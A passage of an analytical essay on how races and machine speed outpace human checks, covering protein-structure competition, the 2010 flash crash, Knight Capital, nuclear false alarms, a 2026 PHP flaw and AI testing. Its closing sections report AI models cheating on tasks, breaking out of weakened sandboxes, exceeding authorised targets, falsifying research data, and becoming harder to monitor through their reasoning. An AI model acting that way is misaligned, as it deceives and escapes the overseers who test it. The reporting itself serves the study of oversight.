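The researchers expected the most important proteins to attract the most rivals. They measured importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite a protein's structure, using facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of papers already written about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins had about a 10 percent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 percent for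 the others. Teams finished the structures of the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

Any extra difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The same lead scientists also did worse work on their more important proteins, so the gap isn't just due to careless scientists choosing prominent topics.

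Structural genomics groups provide a better test of whether the structures of important proteins were of lower quality only because those proteins were harder to work with. These publicly funded teams try to determine the structures of as many different kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain by being first. If difficulty were the only cause, the quality of their structures should have fallen as much for important proteins as it did in other laboratories.

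| Change from a less important to a more important protein | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 |

Quality fell in both the structural genomics groups and the laboratories that competed to publish, but it fell by 0.39 standard deviations more in the competing laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. They consider the estimate cautious because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. It could still be too high if those groups were better equipped to handle difficult proteins. They averaged eight people per structure, compared with fewer than five in the competing laboratories.

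The structural genomics groups were also much faster, averaging 0.6 years from X-ray data to deposit, compared with 1.7 years for the other laboratories, and their structures were slightly better on average. The study is therefore poor evidence that fast work is bad work. It doesn't show that fast work is harmless either, because the groups worked on simpler proteins and the other laboratories usually wrote a paper before depositing a structure. Its evidence is about what scientists do when they fear that someone else will finish first.

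One of its results fits that explanation less well. Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others of similar size, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists would hurry because of the competition they expected, which a race identified afterwards measures poorly. Another possible reason is that the data include only the first team to publish each structure. Teams that win races may be unusually skilled, which could hide the damage from rushing.

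Hill and Stein also measured expected competition by comparing human proteins with those of other species, since medical uses make human proteins more attractive to rivals. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. They estimated that this much extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. These estimates are correct only if competition is the only reason human proteins differ in quality from other proteins of the same size.

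### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked the biologists to imagine having some early results, and randomly told them either that a rival was almost certainly working on a similar project or that there was probably no rival. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others.

The scientists with a rival also planned fewer checks before submitting their paper, but the overall reduction was only 3.4 percent. The reduction was larger, between 5 and 10 percent, for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. The scientists expected to save a third of their time while skipping very few checks. Some may have planned to work longer hours or put other projects aside, and others may not have wanted to admit that they would cut corners. A survey of 8,237 scientists across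 several fields gave broadly similar results, although fewer than 10 percent of the people invited completed it.

The researchers assigned the rival at random, so project difficulty can't explain the difference in this experiment. The archive data don't have this advantage, but they record what scientists actually did. Together, the two sources are good evidence that rivalry leads scientists to finish sooner and do somewhat worse work.

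A race can have this effect even when losing it is not disastrous. In the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that came second received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in top journals, but still got most of the credit that the winners did. So even if Arbel and Tokson are right that the prize for leading in AI is smaller than people think, companies could still hurry to win it.

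### The cost of doing the work again

Other scientists eventually corrected most of the damage. When Hill and Stein replaced each original structure with the best version that anyone later deposited, about three quarters of the estimated loss of quality disappeared. But the best version arrived an average of 4.1 years after the original. In the meantime, drug designers may have had nothing good enough to use, since about 35 percent of the original structures from competing laboratories had too little detail to meet a common standard for drug design.

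The corrections were also expensive, because a scientist who wants a better structure usually has to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by about $120,000, the estimated cost of producing one. This gave a total of between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion after allowing for uncertainty in the cost of each structure. The higher totals include every repeated structure, whether or not it was better than the original. Even the lower totals assume that scientists repeated the work because the first team had rushed, but some may have repeated it because they had better equipment.

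Whether a similar cost arises in AI depends on where the fault lies. A developer can fix some faults with a filter or a little extra training, which is closer to adding a missing entry to a survey than to growing a new crystal. If the fault comes from the main training run, the developer may have to repeat much of that run, which could cost far more than a few extra weeks of checking beforehand. This comparison assumes, as it would for a dangerous drug, that people find the fault while they can still correct it.

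### Deadlines and rivals at AI companies

AI companies resemble the competing laboratories more than they resemble the FDA. An FDA reviewer doesn't profit from selling the drug, but a scientist who decides that a structure is good enough to publish gets the credit for publishing it first. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they decide when to stop testing their own models. If rivalry affects them as it affects scientists, they will rush most on the models that promise the largest commercial advantage. These may also be the most capable models, which need the most careful testing.

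A company may also have a deadline, such as an announced release date. It can postpone that date if its testers find a problem, but it has no control over when a rival releases. Longer schedules are therefore a sensible response to a last-minute rush, but they may do little about a race, because a company that fears losing can finish ahead of schedule.

Structural biologists have tried to reduce the harm to teams whose rivals publish first. Some journals now promise not to penalize a paper because another team has recently published a similar result. In the field's early years, an informal rule also held that once a team announced that it had crystallized a protein, others would leave that protein alone, so the team could take its time over the structure. Hill and Stein report that the rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and that scientists now keep their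 projects secret. AI developers who rely on a similar informal rule would have to maintain it as new competitors enter and the prize becomes more valuable.

Rivalry can also encourage scientists to work harder and publish sooner, so Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition. Their cost estimate leaves out those benefits. Judging competition between AI companies only by the testing it discourages would be equally incomplete, since a rival can also give a company a reason to find and fix faults that customers notice.

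## Markets, missile warning and software patches: when events outrun human review

Drug reviewers and biologists had months to reach a decision. In share trading, missile warning and computer security, people may have only minutes, while the software around them acts in a fraction of a second. Decisions made at this speed can make a whole system unstable.

### Feedback and tight coupling

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. Both used software to set their prices. One seller's price was set at 0.998 times the rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's was set at 1.27 times the rival's, perhaps because that seller didn't have a copy and planned to buy the rival's if an order came in. Each round of repricing multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone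 stepped in.

This is positive feedback, in which the result of an action causes more of the same action. A disturbance grows if each round multiplies it by more than one and dies away if each round multiplies it by less. The speed of the rounds determines whether anyone can intervene. The price of a $35 book takes eight weeks to pass $23 million at one round a day, but less than a minute at one round a second.

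Nobody lost money on the book because nobody had to buy it. The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" when each part acts on the next almost immediately, leaving no time for anyone to stop an error. If university libraries had used software that bought every assigned textbook at the listed price, the sellers' mistake would have cost many of them a lot of money before any librarian noticed.

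Adding a human check would restore some slack, but traders who wait for it often lose out to faster ones. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, who buy and sell all day and hold little at any moment. These accounts normally made 34 percent of the purchases in which a buyer accepted the best price on offer. They made 58 percent just before that price rose and 15 percent just after. They bought at the old price and left slower traders to pay the new one. A firm whose staff approved each trade would nearly always be among the slower traders, so no firm can afford to add the check alone.

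### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the fund had traded partly by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

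High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts but soon resold them, often to each other. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) gives this loop as its short explanation of the crash.

Such a loop becomes dangerous when each sale leads to enough further trading. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to n contracts of trading in total, counting the sale itself and every resale. In response, the program sells another 0.09 × n contracts in the next minute. The selling dies away if n is below about 11 and grows if n is above that. Usually n is small because a contract soon reaches somebody who wants to keep it, but n can become large when fast traders pass the same contracts around.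 The regulators did not estimate n, so this example illustrates how a harmless-looking rule can fail but doesn't prove that the program's rule failed in this way.

Meanwhile, many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were right and how much risk the firm was carrying. The pauses were sensible for each firm, but they left fewer buyers in the market. The E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. By then, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

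At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the crash.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

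The timing is good evidence that the halt helped, though low prices might have brought buyers back anyway. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its selling alone can't have been enough to cause the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had an interest in defending it, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the fund was selling. Those figures are consistent with a crash that depended largely on how other traders reacted.

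### What high-speed traders did and did not cause

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also did not start to behave differently while prices were falling. The relationship between their holdings and prices did not change significantly, but it did for the slower firms that also bought and sold throughout the day.

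Shortly before the halt, however, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further. In a December 2010 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, partly by competing with other sellers for the few remaining buyers. The published version is more cautious and doesn't draw causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

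If the published version is right, testing these traders' programs one at a time would have revealed nothing unusual, because the programs behaved much as they did on any other day and the danger came from their combined effect during a very large sale. Companies that run many AI agents could have the same problem, since an agent that behaves well alone may still contribute to a feedback loop.

### Knight Capital

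In 2012 Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of its own faulty orders, or about $10 million a minute. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. In the days before, Knight installed new software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. When orders with that setting reached the server without the new software, they switched the old function back on.

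That function originally stopped sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop, and didn't test the function afterwards. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had traded enough. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge holding build up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced the limit automatically. Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began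 sending faulty orders too.

Forty-five minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a machine, but Knight had no rule about when to do so.

The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the accident. Knight may have been in a hurry, because the SEC had approved the exchange's new programme only four weeks before the launch, but the SEC did not blame the schedule. Knight's loss is therefore weak evidence that rushed development causes faults, and much better evidence that faster decisions make faults more expensive. A clerk who misread the same 212 orders could have made only a small number of bad trades before somebody noticed.

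### Circuit breakers and the benefits of fast trading

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The United States adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but they required a fall of at least 10 percent, so they didn't trigger on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by just over 9 percent at its lowest point. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes, on every exchange at once, if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 price bands began to replace this rule. Shares can't trade outside their band, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also lowered the market-wide thresholds. Falls of 7 and 13 percent now stop trading for 15 minutes each, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

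The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. Prices kept falling for some time afterwards, but the halts gave investors time to absorb the bad news, and trading resumed in an orderly way after each one.

Other halts have worked less well. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in several hundred securities. Many of these were funds, and traders found it hard to price a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading. A halt can also set off a rush to sell if investors see it coming and expect to be trapped by it. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. With the thresholds so close together, investors who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. The market closed early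 twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

Regulators have generally not tried to ban fast trading, partly because it makes ordinary trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the effects of automated trading using a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange, which automated its price quotes for different shares at different times. As automated trading increased, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares, which saves investors money. They found no clear benefit for small companies' shares. The SEC also credits automated trading with faster execution and "some decreased costs".

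A circuit breaker keeps these savings on ordinary days because it interrupts trading only in an emergency. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim have instead proposed a permanent common rule under which exchanges would hold an auction perhaps every tenth of a second. Being a few millionths of a second ahead would then rarely matter, so firms would have to compete on price. This would remove much of the reward for speed at almost no cost to ordinary investors, but a tenth of a second wouldn't give a person time to check anything.

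### Nuclear false alarms

During the Cold War, a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps 10. Within that time, officers had to detect the launch, judge whether it was real and reach the president, who then had to decide whether to retaliate. Robert Gates, who worked for President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in his memoir that the president had three to seven minutes to decide.

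Warning systems on both sides reported attacks that weren't happening:

| Date | False warning | Cause | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack | Data from a training exercise appeared on live American screens | Radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty chip put 2s where routine test messages should have had 0s | The same stations, and other command posts, whose screens disagreed |
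| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight on high clouds set off Soviet satellite sensors | The size of the attack, and later the ground radar, which detected nothing |

In 1979 the officers took about six minutes to establish that no attack was under way. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Gates describes a night, probably the same one, when Brzezinski heard reports of 220 missiles and then of 2,200. He was about to phone Carter when his military assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

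In both American alarms, the sensors were working properly and the fault was between them and the screens. People found it by checking the sensors directly. Acting on the screens alone would have saved a few minutes but removed the one check that exposed the error, and a faster computer with the same faulty input would have produced the false warning sooner.

The Soviet alarm was harder to check because the satellites were wrong. Ground radar could provide independent evidence, but only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, many minutes into their flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to report before then. By his later account, he decided within about five minutes that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and partly because he didn't trust the new system. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors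 might also have doubted the warning, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war. But a procedure that passed satellite warnings directly to the leadership would have removed his judgement and given the leaders less time to assess the warning themselves.

These cases can't show how often such checks succeed. If one had failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to study it.

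### Would military AI leave less time or more?

Many people who study nuclear weapons fear that AI will shorten the time available for decisions. Software that can find hidden missile launchers or submarines would make it easier to destroy them in a surprise attack. A government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes has a reason to launch them at the first warning. It may also hand more of the process to software because it believes its rival has done so, just as a trading firm automates to avoid being the only one that waits.

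One counterargument is that faster sensing and analysis can leave people more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes 10 minutes to carry out. If analysts need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, the leader has 8 minutes to decide. If software confirms it in 2 minutes, the leader has 18. AI could also compare readings from many more sensors than a human team could, and catch errors like those of 1979 and 1980.

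This is a good argument for using AI to check warnings, but the extra ten minutes are easy to lose. A rival could use the same technology to attack faster, or commanders could shorten the procedure because analysis takes less time. Confirming a warning in two minutes also helps little if it only means reading the same faulty satellite data faster. In 1983 the missing evidence was a radar signal, which no software could have produced sooner because it could not exist yet.

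The case for letting software decide whether to use nuclear weapons is far weaker, especially because one model in Payne's crisis simulations became much more willing to use them in games with a deadline. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over that decision, but they didn't specify how much time those humans should have to make it.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

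PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models.

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif worked out how to exploit them, with help from AI. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that the maintainers had known about the problem.

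The decision not to fix the bugs may have been reasonable given what attackers could do in 2024, but two years of progress in AI helped to make it wrong. Other organisations have probably made many similar decisions about old software, and the number of people available to revisit them has not kept up. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains PHP, was receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stayed about the same.

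The researchers and maintainers kept the flaws secret for months while the largest web hosts installed the fixes. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes a leak before the official release, whereas Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held. Both could be right if word got out early but most attackers still lacked the details. Some attackers evidently had them, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the public fixes. It also reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out.

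Many organisations acted without waiting to see what would happen. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, and TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists the Internet Archive among the other large sites affected. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, that Japanese banks had gone offline. By then, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked.

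That was soon out of date. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network with ties to the American government. But no mass exploitation had been reported by late October, as SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also indicates. Ferreira's 4 November headline describes the flaws as ravaging servers, which goes well beyond the October reports.

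By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show whether it had. The months of secret patching and the temporary closures may have prevented a disaster, but the flaws were difficult to exploit, so many attackers might have failed anyway. Whittaker credits both the secrecy and luck. Someone deciding on 21 October, without knowing how hard the flaws were to exploit, could reasonably have closed a website for a day.

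### Halts that bind everyone

The most successful halt in these cases, on 6 May 2010, was also the shortest, at five seconds. That was enough because every E-mini trade takes place on one exchange, so no trader could gain by continuing to trade while the others stopped. The exchange had also set the trigger and the length of the halt in advance, so nobody had to argue for stopping while prices were collapsing.

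Halts that applied to only some traders helped less on the same afternoon. Trading firms that paused their own systems protected themselves but left the market with fewer buyers. The New York Stock Exchange briefly slowed trading in some shares, but trading in them continued on other exchanges. The later rules for individual shares fixed this by pausing trading on every exchange at once.

In the PHP case, the agreement to keep the flaws secret bound the researchers and the large web hosts and gave them months to install the fixes, but it could not bind an attacker who found the flaws independently. A website that limited access protected only itself. Missile warning has no common halt. Officers can build a pause for checking into their own procedures, but that would not delay an incoming missile.

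China's experience shows that a pause binding everyone can still fail if its trigger is badly chosen. The length of the pause matters too. Traders needed only seconds to reconsider their orders, but researchers might need months to learn how to make a more capable AI system safe. There is also no single exchange that could halt all AI training, so a company that pauses its own training is much like a trading firm that switches off its own system.

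Circuit breakers are easier to copy for AI agents already in use. A company can set limits in advance on how much money an agent may spend, or how many files it may change, before it automatically stops and waits for a person. Knight had such a limit for the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading.

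## Measurements of AI since 2025: capability growth, testing time, safety results and expert ratings

Limits on AI agents work only if whoever sets them knows what the agents can do, and that knowledge goes out of date when capability grows faster than testers can measure it. Sienicki and Sienicki noted that capability and control have no common scale. Researchers can partly address this by comparing the time capability takes to double with the time needed to build a test and the time testers have with a model before its release.

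### How quickly capability is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the best-known measure of AI progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

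In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. These are the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with the yearly growth they imply:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

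Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, so the acceleration is probably real. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an index from the research organisation Epoch AI also shows faster progress from early 2024. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Changing the tasks cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which steepened the trend even though the models had not changed. METR's 95 percent range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

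The measurements are least reliable for the most capable models. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected estimate at about 12 hours and the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. It has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take at least eight hours, and has estimated the times for the rest. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so cheating inflates the results. METR last added a model on 8 May 2026, and by October its table had no figure for any newer frontier model.

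The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work, and scores on it are still well below the maximum. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent did so 2.5 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has an interest in its new model looking good, but the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is too large to dismiss as marketing. About half of that rise is the gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models, which were only about two months old.

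### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

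The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

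A jump from a 0 to a 100 percent success rate can also exaggerate the underlying improvement, because an attack is a chain of steps and one failure can end it. If an attack had 20 steps, a model that managed each with 80 percent reliability would complete the attack about 1 percent of the time, while a model with 99 percent reliability would complete it 82 percent of the time. Tests with graded difficulty show a large but less sudden change. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the success rate on the company's hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

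Estimates of how fast AI hacking ability is growing have gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

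Defenders may also have less time before similar abilities reach people whom no company can monitor. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and remove its safeguards. In tests in 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced models, and the AI Security Institute later found a smaller gap. It cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

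### How long testers get with a model

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI released at least nine numbered versions of its main model, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, or about one every eight weeks. The release rate is weak evidence of development speed, but testers have to start again with each version. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate one model's time horizon and covers several developers, so it skips some releases.

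The first widely reported complaints about testing time concerned OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test*). OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, while one GPT-4 tester had been given six months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

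OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of the model and could see its written reasoning on two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended), because the testing period was short and the model often remarked that it might be in a test. This first-hand account is better evidence than the press reports, because OpenAI published a limitation that reflects badly on its own schedule.

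These reports do not establish that testing windows have shrunk steadily. They cover only one company and compare testers with different jobs, and GPT-4's six months may have been unusual. Calendar time also doesn't measure the amount of testing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks in simulation, which a human team could not have done in six months. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI added these checks while giving at least one outside group very little time to test.

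Automation speeds up some parts of testing much more than others. METR says its roughly 1,000 test runs per model should take about a day. Most of the remaining one to two weeks is spent repairing broken tasks and having people review runs that may have involved cheating. If a company halves the testing time without hiring more reviewers, it will therefore mainly reduce the time available for human work.

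Testers can also face delays. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in its own testing and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during that pause. The institute had tested the model before release in a fully simulated setting, but it published the Zero Energy result almost three months after the release.

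### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then shows only that they are at least that capable. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but in its progress report for February it described even the larger set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

The Zero Energy network took experts five months to build. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubled while they worked. At the earlier estimate of eight months, it would have grown by only about half. Test builders therefore have to design for models that don't exist yet, and faster growth makes the abilities of those models harder to predict. The institute expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for some time, but the two OpenAI models solved it the first time they tried. Irregular's elite challenges show that testers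 can still build tests too hard for current models, but a test that every model fails is also uninformative until one of them starts to succeed.

Safety tests become saturated too. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent, because recent models did so well on them. It also replaced its standard tests of harmful requests with harder examples from real conversations. OpenAI warns that these changes make scores from older system cards hard to compare with new ones. This makes safety trends hard to track over several years.

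Capability growth directly weakens one form of oversight. Testers and automated monitors often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing any such reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). It puts GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon at about 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. More generally, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

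### Safety scores that improved

Many safety measurements moved in the opposite direction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from other systems, and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. OpenAI's system card gives several comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, including one by Apollo. OpenAI published two more at the model's launch and in an account of its preparations.

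| Behaviour tested | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Used outside credentials or files in a weakened sandbox (Anthropic) | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Went beyond the authorised target when a task was hard or impossible (OpenAI) | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Falsified data in a simulated research job (Apollo) | 36% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.17% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Failed to refuse when users tried to trick it into cyber assistance (OpenAI) | 41% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
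| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work (OpenAI) | 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.063% (GPT-6 Astra) |

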